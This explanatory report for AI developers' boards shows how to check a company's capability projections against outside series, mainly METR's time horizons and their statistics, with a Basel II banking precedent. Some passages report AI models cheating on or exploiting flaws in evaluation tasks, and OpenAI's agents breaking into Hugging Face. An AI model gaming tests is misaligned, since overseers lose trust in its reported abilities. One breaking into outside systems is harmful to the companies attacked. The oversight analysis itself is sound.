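# Using outside measurements of AI progress to check a developer's own risk projections

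## What outside capability measurements are and why a board would want them

An outside capability measurement is a figure for how well an AI model does some kind of work, produced and published by an organisation other than the model's developer. Some organisations measure successive models by the same method, and their figures show how fast AI is improving and roughly where each company stands. Developers keep their own figures and also estimate what their next models will be able to do. Those estimates affect when a company tightens its security or holds back a release. Directors can compare an estimate with the outside figures to judge how far to trust it.

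A few organisations publish most of these figures. METR is a nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with running updates, lists a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Epoch AI is a research organisation whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 tests into one general score per model. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. According to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's first public overview draws on two years of tests in fields such as cyber security, biology and autonomous behaviour.

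The companies being measured are frontier AI developers, which train models at or near the limit of current ability. The usual examples are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A *model* is the trained program, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and a developer may use a new model internally before anyone outside the company can. The developer's board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees how management handles serious risks, including a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or one that works against the people who run it.

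### From the test team to the board

Directors' knowledge of a model starts with an *evaluation*, which is any organised attempt to find out what the model can do or tends to do. Many evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models' results can be compared. The tester also chooses a *harness*, which is the software, tools and limits within which the model runs during the test. METR calls the software part a scaffold, and picks one using a small practice set of tasks before the real test. The choice of harness matters because a capable model can look weak if it has poor tools or too little time.

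Benchmarks also become *saturated*: once the best models solve nearly every task, a better model has no way to score higher. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on that document, this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research, and the company still rates the risk "low" but with less conviction. Outside evaluators have the same problem. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

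Staff then compare the results with a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic would treat this threshold as crossed if, among other possibilities, it saw or expected progress at double the earlier rate and automation was a plausible main cause. No single test can show that progress has doubled in speed, because measuring a rate requires results from different times. Because the policy also covers expected progress, the company also needs an *internal projection*, its own estimate of how capable its models will be or when they will reach a given level.

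A *key risk indicator* is a number that managers report regularly because a change in it is a sign that a risk is growing. The time horizon of a company's best model could serve as one. A *reference series* is a sequence of capability measurements that an outside body publishes and that the company or its board uses to check the internal figures.

Anthropic combines all of this in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about development and release. The directors receive the report, together with the internal feedback,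 only after these two approve it. The report also goes to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that selects part of the board, at the same time.

The board and the trust must approve a report only when the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create. In all other cases, directors receive a finished document and a decision that management has already made. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to rud.is.

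### Why the company's own figures need a check

The people who forecast a model's abilities work for the company that wants to release it. Someone has to choose which tests to run, how long to let the model try, which failures to attribute to a broken task, and which past models to include when fitting a trend. Even if everyone is honest, each choice can slightly favor release. A director seldom sees how these choices were made and can't rerun the tests. Even METR, which specializes in this kind of testing, needs at least one to two weeks to put a single model through its tasks.

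In its February 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about use of the model. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found the survey nearly worthless as evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR concluded that, on this evidence alone, it would likely have disagreed with the company.

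METR still agreed with the company's conclusion, because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. Nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating any key field, and METR's own evaluations also supported the conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes in its list of public evidence the time horizons of four Claude models, which METR had measured for other purposes. An existing reference series therefore helped support a conclusion that the company's own evidence could not. The example is limited because METR was both the reviewer and the maker of the series, and because Anthropic's rating did not change. But a director who had only the February report would have reached the right answer for bad reasons, and would have had no warning when the same reasoning later gave a wrong one.

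A full outside review is better than a reference series when a board can get one, but reviews are slow and often optional. Anthropic's policy requires one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, describes the first condition as a very high bar. Since April 2026, the policy has also allowed the trust to request a review. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, pointed out that the trust had not done so for the August report. METR did publish reviews of two sections of that report, on 20 October and 5 November, roughly ten and twelve weeks after Anthropic released it. In the meantime, a board can consult a reference series for free and without anyone's permission.

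### What a series adds, and where it has nothing

The most obvious benefit is a second measurement by people who did not build the model and do not profit from its sale. An outside series can also reach back further than a company's own tests. Developers replace their internal tests as models reach the top scores, which breaks the record, whereas Epoch AI designed its index to compare models over periods longer than any single benchmark stays useful. Outside measurements also cover competitors. A company can test its own models, but it knows much less about what other companies' models can do under the same conditions. If all the leading models improved at about the same pace, a jump in one company's internal figures needs a different explanation than if that company had improved faster than the others.

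However, the series leave a large gap because they mostly cover models the public can already use, while a board's hardest decisions concern a model the company has not yet released. They also omit some released models. METR tells readers not to treat its page as a complete list of the most capable models, and after its May 2026 update the page had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

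Outside evaluators sometimes get access to a developer's internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR ran between 16 February and 16 March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) records that METR had access to the most capable internal models at all four. Such access requires the companies' consent, which can come with conditions. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. The time horizon METR measured also depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. Outside measurements therefore vary in how independent they are of the developer, and they can rest on judgement calls, as internal ones do.

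### A precedent from banking

Banks faced a similar problem under Basel II, the capital rules that the international Basel Committee on Banking Supervision drew up in the 2000s. The rules required banks to hold capital against operational risk, such as losses from fraud, failed systems and lawsuits. With its supervisor's approval, a bank could calculate the amount using its own model, an option called the advanced measurement approach. A lower estimate of its risk left the bank with more money to use elsewhere.

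The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019) required the bank's figure to be comparable to a loss so large that the bank would exceed it in only one year out of a thousand. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach. Five years of data contain almost no information about a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, and the Committee also required banks to use outside loss data, from public sources or industry pools, especially where a bank might face rare but severe events. Each bank needed a systematic process for deciding when to use outside data and how to adjust them to its own size and business. It also had to document its practice and have it independently reviewed from time to time. The Federal Reserve advised that outside data might deserve more weight when a bank had few losses on record or had changed its mix of business.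 An AI developer with a new kind of model is in much the same position, with a short history and a product that keeps changing.

In practice, banks differed in whether and how they used outside losses. The Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2009) covers 42 banks that used the approach or were serious candidates for it. Only 17 reported that outside losses entered their capital calculation directly, and among those the median contribution to the result was 37%. Five of the ten North American banks did this, but none of the seven Japanese banks did. Banks that used the data mostly did so for the purpose the Committee intended. Nineteen used outside losses to estimate the size of rare, large events, and one used them for small, frequent ones. Supervisors also noticed that some banks capped the size of the losses, internal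 or external, that could enter the model, which removes the events for which a bank most needs outside data.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed to abolish the advanced measurement approach. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) explained that the method was so complex, and banks' internal models so varied, that banks had become hard to compare and confidence in their capital figures had eroded. The proposed replacement was a single formula that used a bank's financial statements and its own loss history, but no outside losses. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) criticised the new formula for instability, among other faults.

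The Committee objected to the freedom banks had in building their models, including in how they treated outside data. The lesson for an AI developer's board is to settle which data series it will use, and what adjustments it will accept, before anyone has seen the numbers. Capability scores differ from outside loss data, which recorded money that banks had actually lost. A score records what a model can do in a test, so a board still has to judge how much harm could follow. The AI case is easier in another respect, because METR and Epoch AI often measure the company's own released models, whereas a bank had to guess how well another bank's losses applied to itself.

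### Measurements, forecasts and syntheses

Much of what outsiders publish about AI progress cannot be used to check a developer's projections, because it does not report tests of existing models. A measurement comes from running a model on tasks and scoring the result, while a forecast is a claim about models that nobody has built yet. Surveys of expert panels produce forecasts, and so does the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model of when AI will take over AI research. One organisation can publish both kinds. METR (2026) mentioned in its February progress report that one of its researchers had released a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. If a company's projection differs from a forecast like that, the directors have two opinions and no test result to decide between them. Forecasts can still be worth reading, for instance to find out whether management's view is unusual.

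A synthesis collects other people's findings. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews published research for governments. It is useful for learning which findings experts dispute. It adds little as a check on a number, because its figures come from other sources and are older by the time it is published. If a board paper cites both METR and a synthesis that cites METR, the two citations count as one piece of evidence.

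Measurements and forecasts are easy to confuse on a chart. The points on a METR or Epoch AI chart are measurements, but a trend line that continues past the last point is a forecast, even if METR or Epoch AI drew it. If management expects a certain level of capability by next summer, and a director checks this by extending METR's trend to the same date, the director is comparing two forecasts. They may agree only because management also started from METR's trend. A harder test is to compare the projection management gave the board a year ago with what the outside body measured once the model came out.

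## Identify the company projections that can be checked

To compare old projections with later measurements, directors need a list of what management claimed. Risk reports mix test results with forecasts, descriptions of safeguards and judgements about danger, so someone has to extract the claims about capability from them. Most of these claims are one of four kinds. A *level* claim is about what a model can do now. A *rate* claim is about whether progress has sped up. A *date* claim gives a time by which models will reach some ability or threshold. A *position* claim compares a model with the best ones the public can use.

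Many important claims fit none of these, and staff should set them aside. For example, the case on sabotage in the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) drew on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and an assessment that found no dangerous, coherent goals at odds with the intended ones. All of this concerns what a model tends to do, and time horizons and benchmark scores have almost no bearing on that.

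### What an outside series can test

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, posted on 1 September 2026, makes a level claim. The company judged that its new model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber security in its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. It had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High".

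Outside cyber tests can show whether Astra scores well above GPT-5.6 Sol, but they can't show where Critical begins, because OpenAI defined it by success against real systems, not by a test score. Outside tests are more useful when a company places a model below a threshold. If that model outscores one the company has already placed above the threshold, management has a discrepancy to explain. The August wording was hard to confirm or refute because almost any score is compatible with "cannot rule out".

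An outside series of measurements is best suited to checking claims about the rate of progress, because it covers successive models. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author. If this compares the current pace with that of Anthropic's earlier models, an outside body can check the claim by measuring those models. Anthropic also claimed in the report that AI makes its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to a news item on Webull, an investing platform. An outside series can't check that comparison, because nobody can test the models Anthropic would have built without AI. Staff should therefore find out what a rate is being compared with before looking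 for data to check it.

The outside evidence for a date claim comes later. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions OpenAI's aim of building a model that can do AI research by March 2028. In the meantime, staff can ask management what it expects its best model to score on one outside series in six months and in a year if the plan is on schedule. Each answer is a level claim that someone can check on that date. Vague dates don't allow this. Zinner quotes a prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, in which Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, a statement that no measurement could have shown to be wrong.

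Claims about a developer's position relative to its competitors can be checked only as far as the models are public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5. An outside index can show how far Mythos 5 is from its competitors, but the board has only Anthropic's figures for the extra distance to Model 2. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported in late November that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the leading US companies as often only a few months apart, and Chinese models as generally six to 12 months behind American ones. This claim is easier to check because staff can use the scores of released models to calculate how long each follower took to match the leader.

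Claims about competitive position can also determine what a company must do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Management therefore has a reason to report a small lead to the people who enforce the policy, even if it would like customers to believe in a large one. Directors could compare what management tells each group.

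### Working through a report

Anthropic's policy lists what a Risk Report must contain, which helps staff find the claims. The evidence on each model's capabilities consists mostly of level claims. The discussion of whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold can contain both level and rate claims, and the plans for future monitoring are a good place to look for dates. Position claims may be missing, because the policy requires a comparison with competitors only when Anthropic judges the industry's absolute risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk.

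Some statements combine several claims that have to be separated before they can be checked. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This is a rate claim combined with an implied date claim. It could be misread as a level claim about current models, but Zinner points out that one day earlier Anthropic had published a document in which it considered that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. To check the November determination, a reader would need to know which future models Anthropic meant, how much acceleration it expected, and when, but the filing leaves these out.

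It helps to write down each claim with the model it refers to, the measure, the expected value, the stated uncertainty and the date on which the claim was meant to hold. The date is easy to overlook. Since July 2026, Anthropic's reports have covered the company's models as of a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. For the August report, this was 15 July. The Indian Express, summarising METR's work, lists two later internal models, one that finished training in August or September and another in September or October. By late October, the model described in the August report therefore already had two successors. Anthropic's policy partly makes up for this by requiring the company to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, from misaligned behaviour or automated research, than any model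 it has already analysed in public. Staff should add the claims in those analyses to the list.

### Thresholds stated as rates

Most capability thresholds describe a level, such as the ability to help someone with basic training produce a biological weapon. Several thresholds for AI research instead compare the pace of progress with a historical baseline, so they depend most on trend data.

| Policy | Required speed-up | Baseline |
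|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Double | The rate expected without significant AI contributions to research, and also the fastest extended rate observed without them |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), Critical level | Five times, for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |

Anthropic defines double the rate as two baseline years of progress in a single year. In its worked example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow by a factor of three in a baseline year, for a combined factor of nine. Double the rate would then mean a factor of about 81, because two baseline years give 9 × 9. In general, if progress multiplies some quantity by *g* in a baseline year, the threshold is *g*², not 2*g*, which would be only 18 in this example. For a measure reported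 as a doubling time, the rate doubles when the doubling time halves, for instance from eight months to four.

The rate of progress has to be double both the historical baseline and the rate expected without AI, so the higher of the two sets the threshold. An outside series can help check the historical baseline if it goes back at least three model generations, the minimum period over which Anthropic measures it. The expected rate without AI is a judgement, and so is the date at which AI contributions became "significant". If a company sets that date late, the historical baseline includes a recent period of fast progress, and the next period has to be twice as fast as that higher baseline. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic was fairly confident that its 2025 speed-up came from causes other than AI, although it also considered its models a key factor in the faster trends continuing afterwards.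 A board should ask which years management includes in the baseline and how leaving out 2025 would change the result.

For a doubling to meet the threshold, it must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Capability scores show how fast models improved but not why. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met, whatever the rate of progress, if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

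Anthropic has had trouble wording this threshold clearly. In February 2026 it referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018 to 2024 into one, which could mean doubling either the progress in capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In April it clarified that it meant capabilities. Version 3.4 no longer names a fixed period. In July Anthropic also said it would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were constant or slowing, even if it were still much faster than it would be without AI, because the slowdown from other causes could keep offsetting the speed-up from AI. This makes outside measurements more relevant, because a speed-up that exists only relative to an imagined world without AI no longer counts. But a director comparing a claim from March with one from August should first check whether the definition changed in between.

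The hardest words to check are "observe or expect". There is a good argument for including expectation, since the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmark scores show it, and safeguards that wait for the scores may come too late. But including it also lets a company declare the threshold met, or not met, based on forecasts that outsiders can't see. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) kept METR from communicating some material, including forecasts of metrics for future models. Directors are in a better position than the public because they can ask for the forecast, including the expected scores on any series that outsiders will later publish.

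OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement can also be met in two ways. One is an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. The other is a full generation of improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI decides what counts as a generation, but an outside index could measure the step from o1 to o3 in points and then show how long OpenAI now takes to gain as many. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework doesn't specify how many times faster progress must become, so two people could look at the same chart and disagree about whether it had accelerated substantially. The company's board would need to agree on a number in advance.

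OpenAI's wording may change. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI set out to rewrite its safety rules (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The old framework belonged to a preparedness team that OpenAI dissolved in July (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI still used that framework to classify Astra in September.

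OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposed that developers share capability thresholds based on *perplexity*, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value is better. OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time to help establish a common measure. These figures don't form a reference series as they stand, because the developer produced them. To reproduce them, an outsider would need the same text and the probabilities the model assigns to each word, which companies often don't reveal. If the industry adopts such thresholds, an outside body will need this information before a board can treat perplexity as an independent check.

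### What the law asks for

The EU comes closest to requiring forecasts that can be checked against outside measurements. The AI Act gives companies with the most capable general-purpose models duties concerning "systemic" risks, and they can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories define tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The company includes the estimate in its safety framework, which it sends to the EU's AI Office.

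The Code also calls for signatories to gather "model-independent information", meaning evidence about a risk that does not come from testing their own model. Its suggested methods include market analyses of other models' capabilities and forecasts of general trends, such as those in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. A reference series would fit well here, but the Code doesn't specify one, so a company can choose any series or rely on a literature review instead.

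California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) considers it legally unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Neither law specifies an outside series of measurements or requires developers to estimate when a threshold will be reached.

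GovAI describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three of these laws. The wording of a company's threshold can therefore matter in law as well as inside the company. If a framework promises stronger safeguards once progress has "substantially" accelerated, a regulator will struggle to show that the company broke its promise. Mathur reports that Amodei has proposed going further by requiring companies to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model. At that stage there is no model to test, so the assessment would have to rest on an internal projection.

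### Who receives the claims, and how precise they are

Anthropic's board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, so a director who doubts a figure can ask someone who has read the report but did not write it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, and that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. It is therefore unclear how many decisions reach the committee. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on internal councils, such as the company's AGI Safety Council.

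The information these bodies receive is often vague. In a study for SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The study covers only the companies' written frameworks, not their practices. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the individual scores are out of date.

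The findings on risk indicators are more useful to a board than the ranking. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state how much risk they would accept and to pair each key risk indicator with a measure of how well the safeguards work. If the indicator reached a set value, the safeguards would have to reach a corresponding one. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. A company that adopted the best practices among the twelve would still score only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that includes indicators. It would score 75% on governance, where the median was 20%.

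Only Anthropic documented a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit. If a company has neither, its directors may have to appoint someone themselves if they want the claims sorted and checked by a person other than the forecasters.

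## METR's task time horizons

METR's time horizon is the easiest of the outside series to explain to directors because its unit is hours of human work. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces its growth from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, which could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds. GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours in February 2026. But the 12-hour figure has a narrower meaning than it appears to, and METR warns against trusting the exact value.

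### From test runs to hours

METR needs a set of tasks with known human completion times. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 157 from a collection called HCAST, 66 short software tasks, and five AI research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench. They range from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security to finish as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the model gets. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task's length is four hours, whereas an ordinary average would give five. If nobody attempted a task, or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

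Next, the model attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process. Each attempt passes or fails. Software and human reviewers then look for attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the test, and METR corrects those scores.

The last step is to fit a curve of success rate against task length. METR gives the formula in an analysis of its own statistical choices. In an equivalent but slightly simpler form, the predicted chance of success is

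*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, this is a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero. METR picks the *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It also reduces the influence of groups of similar tasks, which it calls families. In a family of 16, each task gets a quarter of the usual weight, so the family counts as four tasks.

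When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. For a success rate of 80%, (*t*/*h*)^*β* has to equal 1/4, because 1/(1 + 1/4) is 0.8. Solving for *t* gives

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Suppose the 50% horizon, *h*, is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. Then (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes. If *β* were 1 instead, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be three hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. Calculating one horizon from the other requires knowing the slope, so a company should state the success rate whenever it projects a time horizon.

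### What the hours mean

The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long the model works unattended. Models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success rates also vary among tasks of the same length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every 12-hour task. In METR's example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

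The people METR times on its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they don't know the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says its times probably overestimate how long a professional would need for equivalent work in their own job. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer whose time METR records. If management predicts that a model will soon do a day's work for one of the company's own engineers, an eight-hour time horizon would not confirm the prediction.

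A task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide the problems among themselves. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system where each fix reveals another fault.

### Why the intervals are so wide

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each time horizon. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee, who also quotes METR's David Rein stressing that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

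The intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result could vary by resampling the existing data. METR's tasks form about 80 families. In each round, METR draws families at random with repeats allowed, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task, then fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

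The upper end for Opus 4.6 is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. To find the length at which success drops to half, METR needs enough tasks the model mostly fails. If a round happens to leave out the few tasks like this, little data remains to keep the curve from extending to much longer lengths.

The interval around a model's time horizon shows how much the result might change with a new set of similar tasks. METR gives every model largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise many models' horizons together. Two models can therefore have overlapping intervals even if one is clearly better. The intervals also leave out some sources of error, including mistakes in the human completion times and the choice of curve fitted to the results.

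### Changes to the series

A model's measured time horizon can change even when the model does not. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast episode from early January, cites a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of that month, METR (2026) had released Time Horizon 1.1, which put the same model's horizon at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

| | Time Horizon 1.0 (March 2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) |
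|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using the old values for models before 2023 |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. It recalculated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models in the old version. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because recent models' horizons rose and older ones' fell, the doubling time since 2023 became about 20% shorter. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A company that compared its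 projection with the old version in December and the new one in February could have concluded that the whole industry had sped up, when much of the difference came from the change in tasks.

METR also switched the software that runs its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. To measure the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes with Vivaria to 164 with Inspect, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes only a small share of the changes in version 1.1 to the switch, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with Vivaria.

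On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14 hours and 30 minutes, as listed in February, to 11 hours and 59 minutes. METR calculated the doubling times in the table before this correction, so they are probably slightly too short, because the mistake exaggerated the gap between weak and strong models.

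METR added the warning about values above 16 hours on 8 May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. If a model's time horizon is above 16 hours, METR can tell that the model is very capable but can't tell how capable it is.

Older figures stay in circulation after METR revises them. In August 2026, the explanatory notes on METR's page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, although version 1.1 had raised it to more than three and a half hours in January. Press accounts can also mix up the trends. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the doubling time in the original chart as four months. The 2025 paper reported about seven months,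 and four is close to the later figure for models since 2023. A board paper that quotes a doubling time needs to state which version it comes from and which years it covers.

### How far the analysis can move a result

METR focused its analysis of its statistical choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time and was therefore the most sensitive to those choices. The model's horizon is 11 hours and 59 minutes on all the tasks, about 15% of which have public problems and solutions. On the private tasks alone, the horizon is 7 hours and 11 minutes, or 40% less. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%.

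One possible explanation is that Opus 4.6 had seen the public answers during training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of these tasks. METR noted that nearly all of the model's gain over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from RE-Bench, which consists of optimisation problems, and that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at these. Its success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 25% to 100% on another. METR suspects that the result just shows how much influence a few tasks can have. Even so, a handful of problems account for almost five hours of the published figure.

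The choice of curve also matters because METR's curve predicts that a model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Fitting those failures makes the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

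METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Across the reasonable ones, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The most accurate method gave all models the same slope, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

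The human completion times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are likely to be overestimates, so METR expects the noise to inflate the 50% horizons of the best models. METR used one method to estimate that correcting for the noise would lower these horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything between no change and a 60% reduction. A cruder test, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%.

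Most of these alternatives shorten the strongest models' estimated time horizons at 50% success, and many lengthen them at 80%. METR found that estimates based on reasonable choices generally fall within the published intervals, and it still considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

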